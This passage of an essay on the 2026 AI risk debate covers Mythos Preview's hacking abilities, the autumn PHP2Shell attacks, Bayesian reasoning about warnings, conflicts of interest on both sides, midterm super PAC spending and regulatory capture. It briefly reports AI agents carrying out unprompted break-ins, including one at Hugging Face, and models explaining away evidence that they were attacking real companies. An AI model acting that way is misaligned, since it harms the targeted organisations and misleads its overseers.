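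Another critic, the security expert Schneier (2026), complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He was right about the repairs. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted 75 repairs among the 530 serious flaws it had reported in open-source software. It blamed overworked volunteers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Independent security firms had checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model rated as serious, so critics didn't have to take all of Anthropic's figures on trust. About 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

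Mythos Preview was therefore a large advance in turning flaws into working attacks, probably a smaller one in finding them, and a modest one in other kinds of hacking. Fort's results weaken the case for withholding the model more than they weaken the warning. If cheap models that anyone can download can already do much of what Mythos Preview does, withholding it protects people less, but attackers are better equipped than Anthropic claimed.

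Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, nine weeks after the April announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from saying no existing safeguards were good enough to selling a version with safeguards against hacking. The delay was shorter than GPT-2's, so critics can fairly ask how serious the danger was. But OpenAI released GPT-2 after finding no misuse, whereas Anthropic still expected misuse and thought it could now block it.

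### The attacks of autumn 2026

In October the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, says AI was used to find the flaws. Experts feared that attackers would also use AI to break into huge numbers of websites before their owners could install the fixes. Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted.

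The internet company Cloudflare soon counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. But *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked by 22 October. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks had also withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

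On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported a confirmed case in which hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government. So the flaws were dangerous when skilled hackers used them, but nobody reported mass exploitation that month.

Broader attacks did increase. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of known flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

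Both sides can cite that report. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers were exploiting, and judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools were also noisy and easy to detect. These findings are much milder than the most alarming forecasts. But the agency also found that AI made attacks faster and cheaper, and attackers more persistent. It traced this largely to hacking programs combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Anthropic had predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread, and within about six months they had, although not through Mythos Preview.

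Counts of software flaws are easier to misread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'*, reports that researchers and companies had published more than 100,000 flaws by 13 November, over twice as many as in the whole of 2025. The number that need urgent repair has hardly grown, though. The typical time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell by a third, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. That leaves defenders less time, but the drop is smaller than the collapse some experts described.

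There were also false alarms. In mid-November, Microsoft's office software, American air traffic control, several banks and a National Security Agency network all failed within six days, and many people suspected an attack. Backus (2026) reports in *Tech outages are "gentle" compared to what could come* that the US director of national intelligence told Congress the failures were unrelated and came from maintenance and technical changes.

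On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that the testers had planted no flaw for the models to find. The autumn's attacks are therefore a poor guide to what attackers could do once they have models this good.

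### When a warning prevents the harm

If an expert warns that a flaw is dangerous and everyone repairs it, the warning prevents the disaster it predicted, and the expert looks like an alarmist. Ward (2026), in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*, describes the resulting bias in the news, which always covers breaches and never covers patches.

The usual example is the millennium bug. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on software that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong. Programmers credit the repairs. But countries that did much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. Such a comparison is the best way to judge whether a warning prevented anything, because without one, people who issue warnings could take credit whenever the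 harm didn't occur and could never be shown to be wrong.

OpenAI's caution can't explain why no wave of misuse followed GPT-2, because five groups had the full model while OpenAI was still holding it back. Precautions are a better explanation in the case of the PHP warning. Attackers broke into the researcher's unrepaired decoys, and the security company Trail of Bits built an attack that its chief executive says works against ordinary servers. The company's decision not to publish the attack, along with quick repairs, probably prevented some damage, though nobody can say how much.

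Warnings about biological misuse are harder to judge. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards against it because they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help a novice make a biological weapon. No attack followed, but there had been none in the years before either, so it is unclear whether the safeguards prevented one.

### What quiet years can show

No AI system has caused a catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a catastrophe was supposed to be. Suppose a worrier puts the risk at 2 per cent a year and an optimist puts it at 0.1 per cent. The probability of four quiet years is

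- 0.98⁴ = 92.2 per cent if the worrier is right
- 0.999⁴ = 99.6 per cent if the optimist is right

Someone who first thought both were equally likely to be right should now give the worrier a 48 per cent chance instead of 50. At that rate, the worrier's chance would take more than a century of quiet years to fall to 10 per cent.

Extreme forecasts are much easier to refute. If the worrier had put the risk at 50 per cent a year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be only about 6 per cent, and the same observer should now give the worrier about a 6 per cent chance of being right. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore strong evidence against the forecast that GPT-4 would end the world, but almost no evidence against Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 per cent by 2070.

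The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. Hardly anyone in the dispute believes this, because the models keep getting more capable. Years in which chatbots could do little harm provide very little evidence about the risk from systems that can break into computer networks. The record also can't include a correct warning of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

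Engineers who deal with rare disasters study warning signs before one happens. Airlines, for example, investigate near-collisions because they are much more common than crashes. The equivalents for AI are controlled trials, tests of hacking ability, and incidents such as last summer's break-ins by AI agents. These can show danger rising or falling within a year or two, which makes them better evidence than the absence of a catastrophe.

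### What would count against each side

A fair record should also include forecasts that could turn out wrong. Several already have dates, and researchers could easily check others by repeating existing studies.

| Subject | Would count against the worriers | Would count against the optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, by May 2030 | Unemployment stays near its present level while most firms use AI heavily, and hiring of young workers recovers | Unemployment passes 10 per cent without a recession or other shock to explain it |
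| Biology | Novices with the newest models still do no better in the laboratory than those with only the internet | Novices with AI complete the whole sequence several times as often |
| Attacks on infrastructure, by late 2028 | No serious AI-powered attack occurs, even on operators that ignored the warnings | AI-powered attacks cause serious damage, even to operators with good security |
| Loss of control | Unprompted break-ins become rarer as agents become more capable, without much closer supervision | They become more frequent or better hidden, despite the safeguards that optimists thought would be enough |

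The third row uses the NCSC's warning in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Cotra's prediction about hidden operations inside AI companies, which concerns loss of control, can be checked even earlier, at the end of February 2027.

By this standard, the worriers' record so far is poor on elections and mass unemployment, where the forecasts whose dates have passed were wrong. They have been better at predicting what AI systems would be able to do. OpenAI foresaw the uses of language models years ahead, and Anthropic was right that strong hacking tools would spread within months. Worriers have tended to go wrong when they inferred from AI's abilities how much harm people would do with it and how soon.

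Reassurances about AI need the same scrutiny as warnings, although people seldom keep track of the ones that failed. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer questions about such situations. The superforecasters also badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Optimists have so far predicted the slow pace of social change much better than the fast pace of the technology.

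## Who gains from warnings and who gains from reassurance

Forecasts about AI can take years to check, so people often judge them by who is making them. Anthropic warns that AI could be catastrophic and also sells it, while Andreessen says AI will save the world and invests in it. Critics describe two main ways in which a company could profit from warning about its own product. The warning may advertise the product's power, or it may draw attention away from harm the product already does. (Many also suspect companies of wanting rules that shut out smaller rivals, but that depends on what the rules would do.)

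### Danger as advertising

A company that says its AI could end the world may raise its sales and share price, because the warning suggests the AI is powerful, and customers and investors want powerful AI. Newspapers also publicize the warning for free. Bender and Gebru have both made versions of this argument.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined a related term, "criti-hype", in 2021. He aimed it mainly at critics, who he argued take a firm's boasts at face value and replace the hope with fear. One of his examples was the film *The Social Dilemma*, which largely accepted that social media companies could steer people's behaviour as well as they told advertisers they could. A sincere critic can thus help market a company's product without meaning to. But a warning is hype only if it exaggerates, so whether the charge is fair depends on what the product can do.

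If AI companies issued warnings mainly as advertising, we would expect people with nothing to sell to be less worried than the companies. We would also expect warnings to cluster around product launches and share sales, and companies to talk about failures that make a model look powerful, such as hacking, while keeping quiet about those that make it look unreliable.

David Sacks, an investor who became the White House's AI and crypto "czar" in 2025, claimed in April 2026 that Anthropic times alarming studies to coincide with its product releases. Some studies will appear near releases by chance. Suppose a company launches a model every two months, and a critic counts any study published within a week before or after a launch. Those periods cover about 90 days a year, so roughly a quarter of the studies would look suspicious even if the company had picked their dates at random. Since January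 2026, California has also required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. To support his claim, Sacks would need to exclude the documents the law requires and show that well over a quarter of the remaining studies appeared near launches.

His best example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that same month. The announcement was both a warning and a product introduction, because a bank's security team will pay for the same hacking skill that makes a model dangerous to the bank. But outside testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about the model's hacking, so the announcement was fairly accurate even if it was also an advertisement.

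The timing of Amodei's September essay on pacing raised more suspicion. He published it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Karpf notes, telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. The sale went ahead on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion. The shares cost $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

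The advertising theory predicts a record sale like Anthropic's, but investors had a more ordinary reason to buy. The company's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. He also notes that the company was worth far less than the expected $2 trillion, and that its prospectus listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" first among its risks. We can infer little from that wording, because companies have to disclose serious risks to investors and their lawyers tend to list anything that could later lead to a lawsuit.

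A call for slower progress is also unlikely to attract investors who are paying for growth. Albergotti offers a more plausible commercial explanation, that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a company might welcome an agreement that let everyone spend less. The proposal would then be convenient for Anthropic, but not because it made AI sound frightening.

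The evidence fits the prediction about unflattering failures least well. In September, Anthropic reported that its models had explained away evidence that they were attacking real companies. That behavior is unlikely to appeal to businesses deciding whether to let Claude work unsupervised.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply to the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. In a later survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, turned to campaigning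 the same year.

Alexander adds that LeCun, the only one of the three who isn't worried, now runs a $3 billion AI company. That fits poorly with the idea that alarm is what sells AI. It would be unfair to hold this against LeCun, though, because he had dismissed fears of extinction for years before he had a company of his own.

Amodei also had these fears before his company existed. Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discussed how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. His proposal nine years later was close to this.

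That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told *The New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

All this rules out the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude, but commercial interests may still influence which dangers Anthropic publicises and when. The belief that AI will be enormously powerful can lead someone both to fear it and to found an AI company, so it is not very surprising that people who sincerely worry about AI run some of the leading firms.

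Warnings from people who gave up money are harder to explain by commercial motives. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed this could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the threat to his shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start an alignment non-profit, and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level.

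The most famous case is Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Johnston reports that his thread had 173 million views by 25 September, and cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which the public's attention to AI rose more in a week than in the previous year. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. He left about ten weeks before the flotation, and Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. The employees who signed the pacing statement in July risked little by comparison, because they kept their jobs and shares.

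A sacrifice is good evidence that someone believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have given up far more than money for false beliefs. Comparing the two sides by what they have sacrificed is also unfair to optimists, because an employee who thinks AI is safe has no reason to resign over it.

Alexander concludes that all the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false". He is right that companies did not make up the danger. He has much less evidence against the milder claim that companies consider their business interests when choosing which true things to say and when, as nearly every large company does.

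### Sincere, but not to be trusted

Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that the concern "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He complains that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any of them if they interfered with its plans.

Karpf's strongest argument is about the pay of the evaluators who would work inside AI companies. Anthropic, he says, advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for one of those jobs, and will not want to annoy a future employer. If the companies' own funders raise the evaluators' pay to match, the evaluators become dependent on those funders. Karpf compares this to the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen,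 the accountants who approved its fraudulent books.

This is a good reason to worry about who pays the evaluators, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. If anything, someone who believes Amodei about the danger should be more reluctant to let him police it. The complaint that his proposals suit Anthropic is weaker, because a rule can benefit both the public and the company that suggested it. Karpf himself calls all three proposals "potentially good ideas".

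### Do fears of extinction hide present harms?

The second charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Companies have trained models on books and pictures without their creators' permission, and biased systems have treated people unfairly. Contractors in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

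*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets the argument out as premises and a conclusion, and finds that it relies on several unproven causal claims. One premise is that existential-risk talk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear brought in money, that wouldn't show anyone became less concerned about bias.

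Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In three preregistered online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them much more.

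The experiments are strong evidence about what happens when someone reads a few headlines. They are weaker evidence about parliaments, newsrooms and charities, which have limited time, space or money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes this point and contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

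The autumn of 2026 was a rough test, outside the laboratory, of whether warnings about extreme risks distract people from immediate concerns. Coverage of extreme risks was probably heavier than ever, yet in November voters went against data centres, a very immediate concern, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Warnings about the future also did not protect Anthropic from authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. It agreed in 2025 to pay them $1.5 billion.

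The charge of distraction is more plausible when it comes to money. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that try to influence AI policy, reports that campaigners on AI ethics, the group most concerned with bias and similar harms, had no political committees in the midterm elections, while campaigners on safety had tens of millions of dollars. But this is distraction only if some of that money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, and many of the donors became interested in AI because they feared a catastrophe.

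### What the optimists own

People who say AI is safe have interests too. Andreessen's firm has held stakes in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, and strict rules could make all three less valuable. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) describes 18 of the firm's investments. They include $1 million put in October 2025 into Doublespeed, which uses thousands of phones to run fake social media accounts that post AI-made advertising. Johnston chose the most notorious investments he could find, so they are a poor guide to the whole portfolio, but they show that the firm backs businesses that new rules might close.

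Nvidia profits whichever AI company wins. In 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in companies whose leaders later called for slower progress. But most of its money comes from selling chips, and it would sell fewer if companies trained fewer large models. Whatever he believed, Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, therefore had a financial reason to oppose a slowdown.

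The tests that Alexander applies to the worriers give mixed results when applied to the optimists. Independent people, including Narayanan, Kapoor and Pinker, share much of the optimists' view. But nobody can check what Andreessen thought before he had a financial interest, because he has made his living from technology since the early 1990s.

In a September study, Johnston looked for coordination by using AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that criticised AI safety. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, all of which became much more common just after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen's firm or industry-funded political groups.

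The study shows that people with an interest in the outcome were prominent in the backlash, but it doesn't show that they organised it. One would also expect a sudden rise if thousands of people were independently reacting to the biggest AI story of the month. Johnston picked accounts because they were promoting this criticism, so his sample can't show how much of the criticism overall comes from the industry. He didn't run the same analysis on the safety side. Model Republic, which published the study, also publishes the work of Johnston's watchdog group, the Midas Project. Johnston acknowledges that safety groups are well funded too and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

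### Who pays for safety work

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has for years been the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2023, from its published grants, that it had given about $336 million to AI safety, and it has given a good deal more since.

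*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes Coefficient as having close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work there. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined its board.

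Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) presents such ties as a self-reinforcing system. AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups find alarming behaviour, donors subsidise journalists who write about it, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and some of its evidence is little more than guilt by association, such as the political opinions of METR's chief executive. But it has a fair complaint that investors in AI companies also support the bodies that assess those companies. Karpf, who shares little of the foundation's politics, worries about the same dependence.

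One large donor can also make a field look more united than it is, because researchers who share the donor's outlook are more likely to find money and stay. This is a reason to give extra weight to the views of people who became worried without such support. Bengio, for example, went public with his fears two years before he founded LawZero, a non-profit that has received money from Open Philanthropy. None of these ties shows that a particular finding is false. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face before METR investigated it.

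### The money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with the candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with $100 million (Fortune, 2025). Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). In April 2026, the network and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

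Some of Leading the Future's money is hard to trace. One affiliate, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending by technology companies. An investigation by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the network had passed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

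On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a non-profit that favours stronger safeguards. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast sums went to opponents of regulation, according to a report carried by WYSU (2026). Gage puts Anthropic's total at $40 million. Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers also gave their own money to super PACs in the Public First network.

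Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, want to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who takes it. Gage calls them populists because they object mainly to who controls AI. Their backers include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

Estimates of total spending differ slightly. Sataua gives $79 million across 68 seats. Gage, who uses election filings up to 6 November, gives $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. On Gage's figures, the side that favours regulation outspent its opponents by about 60 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with the common picture of a rich industry against a few poor critics, though much of the money for regulation came from an AI company too.

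| Spender | Main sources of money | General-election results that Gage lists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Three Republicans in competitive races lost; one Democrat won; other wins in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei, AI researchers | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, unions, Democratic donors | All their targets lost |

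Supporters of regulation presented the results as a victory, but party explains them better than money does. Excluding the industry's safe seats, the two large networks supported five Democrats, who all won, and eight Republicans, of whom only one did. In the populists' record of "11 for 11", the Ohio Republican Jon Husted is counted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the swing between the parties.

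Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) agree in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that it is unclear how much AI affected the results. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters said the same of corruption and the cost of living.

Win rates are easy to inflate as well. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, boasted of winning about 92 per cent of its races. It had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where spending may earn a politician's gratitude but doesn't change who wins.

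The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future, funded by industry donors, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Public First, on Anthropic's side, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher used his victory speech to reject both Anthropic and OpenAI and promise to regulate them.

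In the general election, Leading the Future's biggest bet in a competitive race was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Curi reports that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

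Money can influence politicians without winning elections, because candidates who fear a well-funded opponent may keep quiet. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates open to regulation because he feared this effect. Lobbying may also matter more than campaigning. Johnston credits Andreessen's firm with helping to get an executive order against state AI laws, a bigger gain than Leading the Future made in any race it entered.

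### An interest is a reason to check

Rejecting a claim because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy. A locksmith who says a lock is weak may want to sell a new one, but the lock may still be weak, and the way to find out is to test it.

A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it stands to gain from it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain would warn about it 90 per cent of the time if it was dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Her warning should raise the chance to 50 per cent. A company that profits from alarm might warn just as often about a dangerous model, but 60 per cent of the time about a safe one. Its warning should raise the chance only to about 14 per cent. If the company were equally likely to warn in either case, its warning should leave the chance at 10 per cent but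 not lower it, because the warning still isn't evidence that the model is safe.

The same reasoning applies to an investor who would call AI safe whatever the facts, so that investor's reassurance is not evidence of safety. It is also why admissions against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight, such as Amodei's statement that his industry had not kept its promises, or Altman's admission about political money.

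Who gains from a claim only matters when there is nothing to go on except someone's word. Outside testers have measured what Mythos Preview can do, and police reports record how often Waymo's cars crash. Anthropic and Waymo have a lot of money at stake in how people interpret those results, which is a good reason to examine the researchers' methods.

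## Whether safety rules would protect the largest companies

Many techno-optimists suspect that AI companies ask for safety rules because the rules would keep out competitors. But executives who sincerely fear AI could also propose a sensible-sounding rule that makes the market too expensive for new firms to enter, so their sincerity doesn't show whether the rule would protect their companies. Better evidence is who has to follow the rule, roughly how much compliance would cost, and which companies supported it.

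### How an industry can gain from regulation

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Most people had assumed that regulation was meant to protect the public. The most valuable thing a government can give established firms is often control over the entry of new competitors. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Each existing airline gained a great deal from this, while each passenger lost too little on a ticket to have reason to hire a lobbyist. Congress ended the controls in 1978, and new airlines soon entered.

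In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers profited without having to say anything in public.

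Andreessen applied this to AI in his 2023 essay for a16z. His Baptists are the people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and shut out start-ups and open-source projects. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and points to banking. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 partly to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and the biggest banks are now much bigger. That is weak evidence, since those banks had been growing for decades and had absorbed several failing rivals in 2008. The argument is more convincing when it describes how a rule would do the damage:

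1. Obeying a rule takes lawyers, auditors, security staff and paperwork, and much of this costs about the same for a firm of any size.
2. A small firm has fewer customers to spread the cost over, so it pays more per customer.
3. Some small firms close, and some founders never start.
4. The large firms that remain face less competition and can charge more.

Suppose a rule costs every AI company $5 million a year, and each customer pays $100 a year. A large company with 100 million customers pays 5 cents per customer, or 0.05 per cent of its revenue. A small one with 500,000 customers pays $10 per customer, or 10 per cent. If their other costs per customer are the same, the large company can raise its price by almost $10 before the small one can undercut it. That would bring in nearly $1 billion more a year, so the large company would be wise to support the rule despite its $5 million cost.

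The example assumes only one large company. If several large companies obey the same rule and compete for the same customers, none of them can raise its price by $10 without losing business to the others. The market for frontier models has several rivals, so a rule that kept out start-ups would probably raise prices much less than in the example. It could still leave customers with fewer new ideas to choose from.

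### Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on this mechanism in the technology industry comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside services, such as advertising and analytics tools, more than 27,000 leading websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer of these services for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, mainly Google and Facebook, and drop smaller ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but the law's effect lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

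*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store, found more lasting damage. It estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Many of the apps that left had hardly any users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell beforehand which would have become popular.

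These studies support the first three steps of the argument, and to some extent the whole theory. Google and Facebook had not wanted the GDPR, yet it helped them against smaller rivals for a time, so a rule can protect large firms that never asked for it. But the GDPR binds almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including very small companies. Most proposed AI safety rules exempt small developers, so how much they would repeat the GDPR's effects depends on which developers they exempt.

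### Altman's licence

The clearest case of an AI company asking for controls on market entry came in May 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. OpenAI had the best model at the time. Altman asked the senators to spare start-ups and open-source projects, and said the pressure should fall on companies like his own and Google. But a start-up would lose an exemption based on capability once its models caught up with the leader's.

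OpenAI was less keen on strict rules in Europe. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials the year before to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and the text that lawmakers later approved did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, though he took this back within days. Mistral, a French start-up hoping to challenge OpenAI, also lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models.

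The final Act sets its main threshold by the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Developers of models above 10^25 FLOPs must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The EU can also apply these rules to a smaller model it considers dangerous enough.

By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about licensing. He told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek had all become much stronger competitors by then, so if he had wanted licensing to keep rivals out, he had more reason to keep asking for it. His change of mind fits the political mood in Washington better than it fits a plan to exclude competitors.

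### The state laws

Congress passed no law on frontier models, so the main contests were in the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, details the thresholds and duties.

| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Companies for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOPs that cost over $100 million to train, and of some modified versions | Safety plan, outside audits, a way to shut the model down, incident reports within 72 hours | For: Elon Musk of xAI and, cautiously, Anthropic. Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z |
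| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOPs, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | For: Anthropic. Against: OpenAI, Meta |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Much the same as SB 53 in its final form | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | For the final version: Anthropic, OpenAI. Against: a16z |

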